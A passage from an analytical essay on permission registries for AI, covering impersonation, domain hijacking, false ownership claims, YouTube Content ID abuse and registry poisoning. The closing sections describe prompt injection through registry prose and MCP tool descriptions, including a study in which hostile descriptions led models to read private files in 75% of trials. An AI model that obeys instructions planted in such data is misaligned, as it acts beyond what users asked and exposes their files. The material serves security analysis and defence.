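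One of the false notices had also targeted a video on the Lord Nazo channel. Minor, who had used false names to have other people's videos removed, had objected with a counter-notice that gave his real name and home address.

On 6 March 2024 the court held Minor liable for knowingly misrepresenting that Bungie had authorised the notices and that the videos infringed its copyright. Minor had not opposed the motion, and the court did not decide the amount of damages. The parties settled that month, according to Law360's running docket page, *Bungie Inc v. Does 1-10* (2022). The *Order of Dismissal* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington then closed the case, but allowed it to be reopened within 60 days if the settlement fell through.

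TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* (2024) reports that a later joint motion asked the court for a permanent injunction and a judgment of $8.1 million, or $150,000 for each of 54 works. The two sides agreed on that sum, so it is not a judge's estimate of the losses the notices caused.

I doubt many victims would get this far. A legal commentary, *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, calls wins under the provision Bungie used "so rare". Bungie could pay for two years of litigation, could search its customer database, and faced a defendant who confessed. An impersonated illustrator is unlikely to have any of these advantages.

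In a permission registry, each of Minor's notices would have been a wrongful refusal, because Bungie, the copyright owner, wanted the videos to stay up. A passport check at the start would probably have deterred him, but it wouldn't have shown whether he worked for CSC, which the registry could have checked with one email to Bungie.

A registry could let each rightsholder list who may act for it, and could write to the rightsholder at an address already on file whenever someone new claims that authority. Bungie would then have heard about the notices from the registry rather than from angry fans. This protects only rightsholders who have already enrolled. Those who have never heard of the registry are easier to impersonate because it has no address on file for them.

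### Why control of a domain name is weak evidence of identity

Several registries for AI use domain names as evidence of who is behind an entry, but this evidence is weak. Domain names are rented, so somebody else can take one when its holder stops paying. Anyone can register a name that resembles an illustrator's. A web designer she hired six years ago may be the one who has the password to her own domain. The registrar that sold her the name can also lose control of her account.

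That last failure happened in July 2024 at Squarespace, a website company that had bought Google's domain business a year earlier and was still transferring roughly 10 million domain names. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that between 9 and 12 July attackers took over the domains of at least a dozen organisations, mostly cryptocurrency businesses such as Compound Finance and Celer Network. Some visitors landed on imitation sites built to steal their funds. According to samczsun, tayvano and AndrewMohawk (2024), security researchers who helped with the response, the attackers also intercepted email and took over some of the victims' Google Workspace accounts.

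The cause is still disputed. The researchers concluded that Squarespace had let people claim migrated accounts that the rightful holders had never set up, without checking that the claimants owned the email addresses. In *Domain Hijacking* (2024), Squarespace blames a weakness in logins through outside providers, which it fixed on 12 July. Contradicting the researchers on both points, it says it found no evidence that unverified email logins played a part or that Workspace accounts were at risk.

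The attackers could edit the domains' settings, so they would have passed any automated test of control that a registry ran. Control of a domain no longer showed who owned it, so Squarespace contacted each customer and validated the customer's identity before returning the accounts. A permission registry that records nothing about its claimants except a domain name would have no other evidence of who they are.

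A registry that checks who controls a domain only at enrolment is also vulnerable to brief hijacks. These takeovers lasted about three days, but a declaration filed during them would have stood until somebody noticed. If the operator checked control twice, 30 days apart, and activated the entry only after the second check, a three-day hijack would fail unless the attackers got the domain back. However, an honest illustrator would also wait a month for protection. The operator could reduce this problem by honouring "forbidden" at once and delaying only "allowed", because wrongful grants are harder to undo, though an impostor could still cause a month of wrongful refusals.

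### The abandoned .mobi directory

Until recently, a certificate authority could check that an applicant controlled a domain by sending a confirmation message to the domain's contact address in WHOIS, a public directory of domain holders. This check worked only if the authority consulted the real directory.

The operator of the .mobi top-level domain moved its WHOIS server to a new address and let the old one expire. Researchers at the security firm watchTowr bought the old address for $20. Their server received about 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems within days, according to SC Media. Several certificate authorities still relied on the old address, so whoever owned it could have given them a false owner for any .mobi domain.

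GlobalSign, one of those authorities, learned of the problem on 9 September 2024 from a journalist at Ars Technica, not from the researchers, according to its incident report (Bonjean, 2024, *GlobalSign*). It stopped issuing .mobi certificates about five hours later and found that it had not wrongly issued any. A wider audit found 264 certificates, across 14 top-level domains, whose checks GlobalSign could no longer rely on, and it had revoked them all by 13 September.

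The cause was an outdated list of WHOIS servers that GlobalSign maintained itself, partly to support new domain endings launched by a sister company. GlobalSign corrected the list against the official one, then decided that the official list was also unreliable and switched off all automated WHOIS checks. ICANN (2025) told registries and registrars that WHOIS has no defined method for finding the authoritative server, and urged them to keep the domains of their retired servers indefinitely.

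No published account describes anyone using the .mobi flaw to obtain a certificate for a criminal purpose. The flaw is still relevant to permission registries, because a pipeline with a registry's address hard-coded could keep querying that address after the registry has moved.

### What changed in the rules

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, responded within two months. Its *Ballot SC080v3* (2024) passed without opposition and ended the use of WHOIS contacts. A year later, its *Ballot SC-090* (2025) set end dates for every remaining check by email or phone. Zacharopoulos (2026) announced in *Results of Review Period* that the ballot took effect on 12 January 2026.

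| From | Change for certificate authorities |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | They may not take contact details from WHOIS websites, or use stored WHOIS server information more than 48 hours old |
| 15 July 2025 | They may not issue certificates on the strength of a message or call to a WHOIS contact |
| 15 March 2027 | The remaining phone checks end |
| 15 March 2028 | The remaining email checks end |

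Google counts 11 older methods that these two ballots and a third one retire.

The reasoning behind the 2025 ballot applies directly to permission registries. The ballot calls email and phone checks a "weak binding" because someone who can read an inbox does not necessarily control the domain. It adds that a breach at one email provider could give attackers certificates for any number of domains, through no fault of the domain owners or the certificate authority. A registry that enrols illustrators by sending a link to an email address would be using a check that the web's certificate system has decided to abandon, and using it to establish something harder to verify than control of a domain.

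The remaining methods, such as placing a file on the applicant's website, are better tests of control, but they also fail when someone other than the owner controls the domain. Arghire (2026), in *Google Domains Impacted by Recent ccTLD Hijacks*, reports that attackers hijacked three country-code top-level domains, .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), and obtained certificates for several Google domains. Whoever controls a country-code domain can redirect the names under it, so a certificate authority could carry out its checks correctly and still mistake the attackers for Google.

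Registrar takeovers have continued. In May 2025 attackers redirected curve.fi, the domain of the cryptocurrency exchange Curve Finance, through its registrar, and the exchange moved to another domain. On 30 and 31 October 2026 at least 12 cryptocurrency sites began sending visitors to pages designed to empty the visitors' wallets, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated*. One victim, Kintsu, said the hijack took place at the registrar level and was beyond its control. Investigators had not confirmed how the attackers got in or whether the incidents had a common cause.

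Nearly all the victims in these registrar cases dealt in cryptocurrency, where a thief gets paid within minutes. An illustrator's domain is a much less attractive target today, but that could change if control of it were enough to redirect her licence fees.

### The case for stronger proof of identity

The cases above give some support to the idea that registries should verify who their claimants are. Minor withdrew notices when Google asked for documents, and Squarespace distinguished owners from thieves by validating their identities. A verified name also tells the victim whom to sue, which Bungie spent three months trying to find out.

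Tools for verifying claimants' identities are improving. Under EU law, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and the provider must verify the signer's identity before issuing the certificate behind it. Member states are due to offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which people can use to prove who they are online. The verifiable legal entity identifier is a digital credential for companies that is tied to a checked company record and can also show that a named person holds a particular role there. One ballot listed by the CA/Browser Forum lets email certificate issuers accept mobile driving licences as proof of a person's identity.

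The company credential comes closest to what a registry needs because it provides some evidence of authority as well as identity. It could show that someone is CSC's head of enforcement, but Bungie would have to issue its own credential to show that CSC acts for it. Signed declarations, such as those in the CommonsDB prototype, have the same limit.

A legal name may also be the wrong thing to verify. Suppose the illustrator is Anna Kovács on her passport but signs her drawings "Lumen". A perfect identity check would show that someone named Anna Kovács wants to register Lumen's lighthouse, but not whether she is Lumen. A post from the account where Lumen has published drawings for eight years would be better evidence, because it would show that she controls the account. The researchers who documented the Squarespace takeovers published under online handles, and readers could judge them by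 those handles' records. For artists with pen names, I think a registry needs evidence of both legal identity and control.

### What identity checks cost

A large rightsholder can verify its identity once and spread the cost over a million works, while an illustrator goes through the same procedure for a few hundred drawings that may never earn a licence fee. EU wallets must let individuals make qualified signatures free of charge, but member states may limit this to non-professional purposes, which might exclude an illustrator reserving rights in drawings she sells for a living.

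False rejections matter more than the fee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million genuine creators and 1,000 impostors apply to a registry. Its identity check stops 95% of the impostors but also turns away 2% of the genuine creators, because of expired documents or poor cameras. The check then stops 950 impostors and shuts out 20,000 creators, about 21 for each impostor. But if each impostor would have filed 96 false declarations, as many as Minor's notices, the check also prevents 91,200 false declarations. Whether it is worth having depends on how many false declarations each impostor would file, which nobody yet knows for registries of this kind.

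A registry that requires proof of identity would turn away some groups of creators more than others. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have identity documents that the registry might not accept. A Brazilian illustrator has copyright in Europe without any paperwork but can't expect an EU member state to issue her a digital identity wallet. If the registry accepted only European credentials, it would protect her less than a European illustrator, which would be hard to reconcile with the Berne Convention's ban on formalities for foreign authors.

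Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. The World Wide Web Consortium's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposed web standards, has warned about the abuse of digital credentials. When showing a government credential becomes easy, websites have more reason to demand one, even when they don't need it, and people lose the option of acting anonymously. A permission registry could contribute to this problem. A political cartoonist who wants to keep her work out of training data shouldn't have to put her legal name in a database that every AI developer can query.

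The operator could verify her name privately and publish only that it had done so, but it would then hold a file linking pen names to passports, which would be worth stealing. Newer credentials can prove a single fact, such as the holder being over 18, without revealing a name. They protect her better, but proving that a real person made the entry doesn't help much against impersonation, because Minor was also a real person.

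### Synthetic faces and documents

Many remote identity checks ask for a photograph of a document and a short video of the applicant's face, and generative AI can now imitate both. Hong Kong police have described a case in which fraudsters applied for loans and bank accounts with lost identity cards and fooled facial recognition with deepfakes at least 20 times. In early 2024 a reporter for 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a synthetic image of a British passport. The American standards institute NIST revised its digital identity guidelines in 2025 to add controls against forged media.

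Those incidents are more than two years old, and image and video generators have improved a good deal since. The incidents show that such checks can fail, but not how often, which an operator would need to know to decide how much to rely on them. The danger is probably greatest for registries of likenesses, such as the Human Consent Registry. Actors have more reason than most people to register their faces, and an impersonator could use hours of existing footage to imitate them.

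Digital credentials are harder to fake. An AI-generated picture of a passport can pass a camera check, but it can't reproduce the issuing state's digital signature on the passport's chip or on a credential in a wallet. But if a state issues the wallet after a video check, an impostor who passes that check receives a genuine credential in somebody else's name. Requiring chips or wallets also excludes more of the people who already struggle to prove who they are.

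A registry can vary the proof it requires with the type of request. It could accept a confirmed account for a "forbidden" entry on a handful of works, but require verified identity and written authority before it issues an "allowed" signal, directs a licence fee or admits entries in bulk. The illustrator could then protect the lighthouse in a few minutes, while the registry would ask somebody in Minor's position for documents before the entries took effect, not after. An impostor who wanted to block only one well-known work would still succeed, and the work's owner would have to notice and complain.

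## False declarations of ownership

An identity check can correctly identify a registrant and still let a false entry through. Suppose the fan who reposted the lighthouse drawing registers it as his own, using his real name and passport. He passes the check, but his claim to own the drawing is false. He may be lying, or he may believe that recolouring the sky made the picture his.

### What a signature proves

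If the fan signs his declaration digitally, the signature proves only that he made it, which nobody disputes. Péter and Kocsis trace what happens when others rely on a false signed statement in *Towards Faulty Claim Impact Analysis & Mitigation in Verifiable-Credential-Driven Collaborations*. In their example, a warehouse signs a digital credential for 50 tons of copper wire when it has only 30. The customer relies on that credential to sign an order confirmation, and the supplier relies on the confirmation to sign a shipping order. Every signature is valid, but the carrier can't collect the wire.

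Permission records can form the same kind of chain. A licensing service might copy the fan's entry and list him as the person to pay, and a second registry might import the entry from the service. If the illustrator gets the first entry cancelled, the other two remain unless somebody recorded where they came from. Péter and Kocsis suggest quarantining anything that rests on a discredited claim. They also suggest asking for statements from several parties with different interests, who are less likely to lie together. For example, a publisher that once paid the illustrator for the drawing would support her claim better than a friend of the fan would support his.

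Signatures are even weaker for files that contain other people's work. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) raises this problem for signed metadata. A publisher can truthfully sign a book cover as its own product even though the illustrator still owns the drawing of a lighthouse on it. If the publisher registers the cover, a fingerprint that tolerates cropping may match the drawing alone to the publisher's entry.

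### Why there is little to check a claim against

Because copyright arises automatically, an operator who doubted the fan would struggle to find a record that settled who owned the work. The United States has a public copyright register, but registration is voluntary and the Copyright Office generally takes the applicant's word for who created a work. Later sales may also be missing from the register, because a contract that transfers the rights can be valid without anyone recording it.

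Two people can also register the same file and both be telling the truth. A recorded song involves at least two sets of rights, one in the composition and one in the recording, and different companies often own them. An operator that treated every overlapping claim as fraud would accuse many honest publishers.

The remaining evidence is indirect, such as early sketches, layered working files, dated posts and invoices. A person can weigh this evidence for one drawing in perhaps half an hour, but doing so for a million drawings would be expensive. The Commission's study said that its registry would not adjudicate ownership, and there were practical reasons for that limit.

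### What takedown notices show

Much of the public evidence on false copyright claims comes from takedown notices, because the Lumen project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center archives copies of them. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) covers six months of the archive from 2013, with 288,675 notices containing 108,331,663 removal requests. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points.

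They found 28.4% of the requests questionable, mostly for reasons other than false ownership claims. Some requests failed to identify the work clearly, and others targeted possible fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and teaching. About one request in 25 targeted material that plainly was not the work in question, which suggests that the archive contained some 4.5 million mismatched requests. For example, one notice about a song by the singer Usher targeted the film *House of Usher*.

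A second sample, of 1,732 requests about Google Image Search, is closer to the illustrator's situation because individuals and small businesses sent many of them. Of these requests, 70.2% were questionable, but one person with no real copyright complaint had sent more than half of the sample. Among the rest, 36.8% were questionable and 6.1% raised doubts about ownership. In the ownership cases, the sender was the person in the photograph, but the copyright normally belongs to the photographer. These people probably weren't lying, and a registry that asked only "Is this your picture?" would collect false declarations of ownership from people who made the same honest mistake.

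The study is narrower than its title suggests. Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests in the archive, and a gift from Google paid for part of the research. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the widely reported figure of almost 30% doesn't describe takedown notices in general. That is correct, and Urban and colleagues give the same warning. But they probably undercounted flawed requests. In 26% of cases the reviewers couldn't examine the targeted material, usually because it was gone, and they assumed the sender was right unless something suggested otherwise.

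The sample is also 13 years old. Google Search processed more than 5 billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. That is about 23 times the annual rate in the 2013 data, and many of the 2025 requests concerned pages that Google had never indexed. The old percentages may not apply to current requests.

### Rivals who file false claims

In November 2023 Google sued two people in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, in a federal court in California. The complaint (Google, 2023) accused them of sending fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) explains that they allegedly opened at least 65 Google accounts to send the notices and remove competitors who sold similar T-shirts. The 117,000 in the headline is the number of addresses, and a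 single notice can list many.

Google says in its announcement, *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, that the claims led to the removal of over 100,000 businesses' websites and cost the businesses millions of dollars. The accounts also used made-up names, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, so identity checks might have stopped some of the claims.

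The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) on 27 September 2024, along with an injunction against further false notices. A default judgment means nobody contested Google's account. An American injunction is also hard to enforce against people in Vietnam who can open new accounts under new names.

### Backdated copies and missing journalism

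Ownership disputes often depend on who published first, so a false date can support a false claim. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, found nearly 34,000 notices that seemed to misuse the takedown process. The notices relied on backdated copies of articles, which made the originals look like the copies. In 2023, several such notices targeted Byline Times, a British investigative site, over its reporting on Russia.

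Some false copyright notices cite an original that is plainly unrelated to the work they target. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) describes a notice sent in June 2026 against a story in Waugh's own publication, Press Gazette, that criticised the casino marketing company Clickout Media. The notice, in the name of "DRF Corporation", claimed that the story copied a Reddit post, but the post was about another subject. Google removed the story from its search results at once and restored it after a few days. It never told Press Gazette about the removal, and staff learned of it from search specialists. The same name appeared on more than 10,000 other requests. Waugh leaves open who was behind them.

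Other accounts suggest some of this work is organised. The Berkman Klein Center's *Takedowns* (2024) quotes Lumen on a campaign of tens of thousands of nearly identical notices from fake senders in dozens of countries. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) complains that Google acts on notices from companies that don't exist. Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?* (2023) points to leaked documents about Eliminalia, a Spanish firm that hid public-interest information for clients including scammers and convicted criminals. Waugh found freelancers offering takedown services for as little as €20 a request.

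Google has replied that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. That may well be true, but it gives a newspaper little protection, because the dishonest minority choose their targets. Waugh also cites research suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million requests a day. Even at one million, each reviewer would have 2.9 seconds per request in an eight-hour shift, so people can't be examining most of them.

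A permission registry could prevent simple backdating by stamping each entry with the time the operator received it. But the stamp would not show when somebody made the drawing. Suppose the illustrator posted her lighthouse drawing in March, the fan registered it in April, and the illustrator first heard of the registry in October. If the operator resolved conflicts in favour of the earlier entry, it would recognise the fan as the owner.

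### YouTube's figures

Content ID, YouTube's automated copyright system, is probably the closest thing to a large permission registry that already works. Approved rightsholders supply reference recordings, which YouTube's software fingerprints and compares with users' uploads. When it finds a match, YouTube blocks the video, tracks its audience or directs its advertising revenue to the rightsholder, depending on what the rightsholder chose in advance.

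YouTube's Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Rightsholders without access to Content ID can use a public web form.

| 2025 | Content ID | Public web form |
|---|---|---|
| Rightsholders who used it | 4,454 | 295,531 |
| Claims or removals that uploaders contested | 12,840,608 (0.51%) | Just over 267,000 (9.9%) |
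| Requests that YouTube judged likely false claims of ownership | No separate figure | Over 6% |

The 6% figure is the most direct published measure of false ownership declarations. YouTube also reports that the rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times higher on the web form than across its other tools, which suggests that restricting access helps. Both figures cover only the abuse that YouTube's reviewers recognised, so they exclude false claimants whose paperwork convinced the reviewers.

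The dispute rate of 0.51% is a much weaker measure of accuracy, because uploaders only dispute claims they notice and care about. In over 90% of cases the claimant leaves the video up and takes the advertising revenue, so an uploader who wasn't earning any loses nothing. Anyone who keeps contesting a claim also risks a formal removal request and a penalty against their channel. The 99.49% of claims that went undisputed therefore include correct claims, trivial ones and an unknown number of false ones.

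Uploaders won 67.42% of the disputes, or about 8.66 million, but the claims they defeated were not necessarily false. According to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers the second half of 2023, an uploader wins when the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond in time. Some of those claimants may have owned the music but decided the dispute wasn't worth contesting. The disputes that uploaders won also represent only 0.35% of all claims. If 1% of the undisputed claims were wrong, they would add another 24.9 million. Courts settle almost none of these conflicts. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the rightsholder had to sue to prevail, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

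In an independent test of Content ID for *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to YouTube. The system flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The researchers describe the matching technology as advanced. They blame the wrongful flags on copyright trolls, who claim rights in order to extract money, and attribute the wider imbalance mainly to YouTube's rules on who gets access to Content ID.

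The audit's 45% is a share of uploads that nobody should have claimed, while YouTube's 0.51% is a share of claims, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Suppose nobody is entitled to claim 10 of 1,000 uploads. At the audit's rates, Content ID would claim 4.5 of those 10 and 544.5 of the other 990, so fewer than 1% of its claims would be wrong. If nobody were entitled to claim 300 of the uploads, 135 of its 520 claims would be wrong, or 26%. Neither the real mix of uploads nor the real share of false claims is known.

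### MediaMuv

Although access to Content ID is restricted, Webster Batista Fernandez and Jose Teran used it to collect about $23.4 million for music they didn't own. They claimed more than 50,000 song titles. According to the US Department of Justice, Teran admitted that they created their company, MediaMuv LLC, to steal royalties.

TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reports that MediaMuv was not an approved member of Content ID but worked through a trusted company that was. The men behind MediaMuv used forged documents, among other means, to persuade YouTube and an intermediary that they owned the music, according to TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam*. The scheme ran for almost four years.

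Musicians were complaining on Google's support forums in 2017, and one complaint drew more than 150 replies, according to TorrentFreak (2021). Some said that when they uploaded their own songs, the system identified them as MediaMuv's. The indictment followed in November 2021. The US Department of Justice's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Pleads Guilty to Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* lists 30 charges, including wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft.

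Batista pleaded guilty in April 2022 and Teran in early 2023. Teran received 70 months in prison and Batista 46. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that hundreds of artists came forward after the prosecution and that the court ordered the men to pay $3.3 million in restitution. The restitution was about 14% of what they had taken.

The scheme took in an average of roughly $468 per title, or a little under $120 a year. Popular songs must have earned far more than that, and most songs far less. The typical victim lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, which may help explain why the scheme lasted so long despite public complaints.

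Once YouTube had accepted a recording as Batista and Teran's, its software searched for videos that used it and claimed them. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* points out that one abusive reference file can produce thousands of automated claims. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the matching failed. Better matching would have earned Batista and Teran more money, because it would have found more copies.

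A permission registry that took bulk entries from approved suppliers would have a similar weak point, because the operator would check the supplier but rely on the supplier to check its customers. A false "forbidden" entry might also be harder to discover than MediaMuv's claims were. No money changes hands, so there are no missing royalties to alert the victim and no bank records for a prosecutor.

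### Two hypothetical examples

The numbers in both examples are invented, and they show how errors of ownership and errors of matching grow in different ways.

If claimants place 10,000 false declarations in a registry and each matches a different 50 copies on the web, pipelines that obey the registry will mishandle 500,000 files. Dishonest claimants will prefer popular works, which have more copies. If 100 of the declarations each match 5,000 copies and the rest still match 50, the total rises to 995,000, and those 100 account for about half of it. Cancelling them would correct all future lookups of their copies, but it wouldn't add wrongly excluded works to a finished training run or remove wrongly included ones.

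In a second hypothetical example, a pipeline checks 5 billion files, and one file in a million matches an entry for somebody else's work. The pipeline will make 5,000 false matches (5,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000), even if every declaration in the registry is true.

One in a million is a demanding standard if it applies to each file, because the pipeline compares every file with the whole registry. With 100 million registered works, the chance of a false match in any single comparison would have to be about one in 100 trillion. Under the random-bit model of 64-bit codes described earlier, accepting codes that differ in up to three bits would meet that standard and produce about 1,200 false matches over the 5 billion files. Raising the limit to four bits would produce about 18,400.

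A tighter threshold or a second code would reduce these errors but would not prevent false declarations, in which a correct match leads to a false claim of ownership.

### How often do ISCC codes collide?

No agreed figure exists for how often different works produce matching ISCC codes. Bitkom calls the technology outdated and "collision-prone", but its paper gives no measured collision rate. Bitkom warns that even modest error rates would produce huge numbers of false matches and missed copies across the web, and says nobody has properly defined how similar two codes must be for their works to count as the same.

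Wolters Kluwer's commentary in favor of the ISCC compares a content fingerprint to a DNA sequence but doesn't discuss collision rates.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating the ISCC as one code. Bitkom's complaint is plausible when the content-code is used alone with a loose threshold. It is much weaker if the pipeline requires a second layer to match as well, although the pipeline would then miss some of the altered copies.

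Both sides have a stake in the answer. Bitkom represents technology companies, some of which would have to run the lookups, and the commentary openly argues for fingerprints. For a convincing test, researchers would need to add altered copies to a large collection of works known to be different, then publish the false matches and missed copies at each threshold. They would need separate results for photographs, line drawings and short texts, because a six-line drawing of a lighthouse gives the software much less to compare than a detailed photograph.

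### False claims over AI models

A company that suspects a rival of copying its AI model can support its claim of ownership with a watermark, which is a hidden response it planted during training, or a fingerprint, which is a pattern in how the model answers. Researchers call settling such claims "model ownership resolution". They had mostly worried about thieves who disguise a stolen model.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu et al., 2024) found that dishonest accusers could use common schemes for resolving model ownership to support claims against models that other people had trained independently. The paper confirmed this on a commercial image-recognition service from Amazon. Broadly, the schemes gave accusers too much freedom to choose their own evidence.

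*FIT-Print* (Shao et al., 2025) later proposed restricting that freedom by testing whether a suspect model gives one specific pattern of answers, instead of measuring whether two models broadly resemble each other. Public accusations have continued. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published a statistical comparison that it said showed Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it. A registry that accepted such comparisons as proof of ownership would favor whoever published first, unless the operator or another neutral party chose the test.

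### The penalty for a false claim

Section 512(f), the DMCA's penalty for misrepresentation, covers only senders who knowingly misrepresent, which excludes most honest mistakes and some careless ones. The leading case, Lenz v. Universal, began in 2007 when Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that a sender must consider fair use before demanding removal, but that a sender who sincerely believes the use is infringing is not liable, even if the belief is unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018.

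Under that rule, the people who claimed photographs of themselves would probably owe nothing, and neither would the fan if he really believed that recolouring the sky gave him ownership. Deliberate liars are liable in principle, but most of the plaintiffs known to have succeeded had money. Bungie won against Nicholas Minor, and Google won by default against the T-shirt sellers. YouTube sued a man who had used false identities to file notices against video makers and then demanded payment to withdraw them. He apologised and agreed to pay $25,000, according to the UBC Allard School of Law. Batista and Teran went to prison under ordinary fraud law, which applied because they had taken money.

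The DMCA also requires more of the person who objects to a removal than of the person who requests it. An uploader who objects must swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The sender of the original notice must have a good-faith belief that the use is infringing, but swears only to having authority to act for the owner. Techdirt argues that this deters many people from objecting to wrongful removals. Urban and colleagues recommended extending the sender's oath to the substance of the claim, raising the penalties, making damages easier to win, and abolishing the ten-day wait before material goes back up. Congress has not adopted these proposals.

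Section 512(f) of the DMCA probably wouldn't cover a false registry entry, since it applies only to takedown notices and counter-notices. An operator would have to write penalties for false entries into its terms of use, or legislators would have to create them.

Counter-notices depend on someone noticing the problem. Urban and colleagues found none in their samples, and the companies they interviewed said people rarely used them. On YouTube's web form, uploaders now contest nearly one removal in ten, perhaps because a missing video is hard to overlook. The illustrator would get no such warning if a training pipeline dropped her drawing because of the fan's entry, or used it because he had entered "allowed". The operator could let anyone search the registry by fingerprint, and could alert registered claimants when someone else claimed a matching work. As with impersonation, alerts would help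 only people who had already enrolled. The illustrator also has no outside panel to turn to, like those that hear disputes over domain names.

The DMCA requires services to have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, but has no matching rule for people who repeatedly send false notices. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices, and then to suspend handling of their notices if they continue. Péter and Kocsis propose similarly refusing new signed credentials from an issuer whose rate of false claims passes a threshold.

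It is hard to set a fair threshold for suspending accounts over false declarations. A supplier with a million entries and an error rate of 0.1% has made 1,000 false declarations, while an illustrator who gets one of her ten entries wrong has an error rate of 10%. A limit on the error rate would suspend the illustrator but not the supplier, and a limit on the number of errors would do the reverse. Neither limit stops somebody who can open another account, as the T-shirt sellers allegedly did at least 65 times.

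Courtney Radsch, a researcher on media and digital governance whom Waugh interviewed, suggests requiring evidence of copyright for claims against news organisations and capping how many claims anyone can file at once. A cap would suit a registry fairly well if it applied only to claimants who had shown no evidence. With a limit of 100 unverified entries per account, 65 accounts could file at most 6,500 declarations, and MediaMuv would have needed 500 accounts for the 50,000 songs it claimed. An illustrator with 2,000 drawings would also reach the limit and have to send in her sketches and invoices to register the rest.

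## Registry poisoning

The T-shirt sellers and MediaMuv made false claims to get traffic or royalties from particular works. In registry poisoning, someone adds a misleading entry to steer the machines that read the registry. Admission rules are supposed to keep such entries out, but they have failed in several recent cases.

Poisoning is deliberate, unlike a single mistaken claim. Someone who registers a photograph because she appears in it has made one mistake, which an email may be enough to correct. A poisoner chooses entries for their effect on the systems that rely on the registry, and can replace any that the operator deletes.

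Registry poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material for a model to learn from. Training-data poisoning changes the model itself, and deleting the material afterwards doesn't undo the change. Registry poisoning gives a system a wrong answer when it looks up a permission, so the system gets the right answer again once the operator has removed the entry and any copies of the registry have been updated.

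### Two kinds of harm

A poisoned entry can change which party a system trusts. An entry for a drawing might direct the licence fee to a stranger, and an entry for a calendar tool might point to a stranger's server. This can work even on a system that doesn't understand language, because the system only has to follow a false pointer or value.

The other harm can arise when a language model reads the prose in an entry, such as a description or licence terms, and mistakes part of it for an instruction. For example, a claimant could add a sentence to a drawing's licence terms telling the agent to treat all of the claimant's other entries as verified. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work even if everything else in the entry is true, so checking who owns the drawing wouldn't detect it.

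### Abandoned accounts in tool registries

Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 MCP server listings from six public registries in June and July 2025, before the official MCP Registry opened. Four of the six registries only link to code that publishers host elsewhere, and over 99% of those links led to GitHub.

The registries were vulnerable because GitHub account names can change hands. A name becomes available 90 days after a developer deletes the account, and an old name also becomes available when a developer renames an account. The registries kept listing the old addresses, so anyone who took over such a name could put different code where users expected the original.

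Li and Gao found 212 listings exposed through deleted accounts and 304 through renamed ones. The renamed accounts are harder to spot because GitHub forwards visitors to the new address until somebody claims the old name, so the link still appears to work.

The 516 listings are about 1% of the 52,539 in the four link-only registries. The study adds up each registry's total, so some servers are counted more than once. The figure measures only exposure, since the researchers did not take over any accounts and an exposed listing may never attract an attacker. The cause is neglect, and routine checking probably makes a large difference, since dead links made up 6.75% of the listings on the registry mcp.so but 0.14% on Pulse MCP.

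Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens among 5,659 set-up examples on mcp.so. Developers had pasted them in by mistake, and five still worked. Such a token can let a stranger alter the publisher's real code, which would make the server unsafe even if the registry's link was correct. The researchers sent mcp.so a list of the affected servers in August 2025.

### Instructions inside tool descriptions

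An MCP server describes each of its tools, and the application running the model passes these descriptions to the model so that it can choose which tool to use. Li and Gao tested whether a hostile description could make the model do something the user had not asked for, such as reading private files. They ran each test five times on each of ten combinations of application and model. By their reported rates, the hostile descriptions succeeded in 113 of 150 trials, or 75%.

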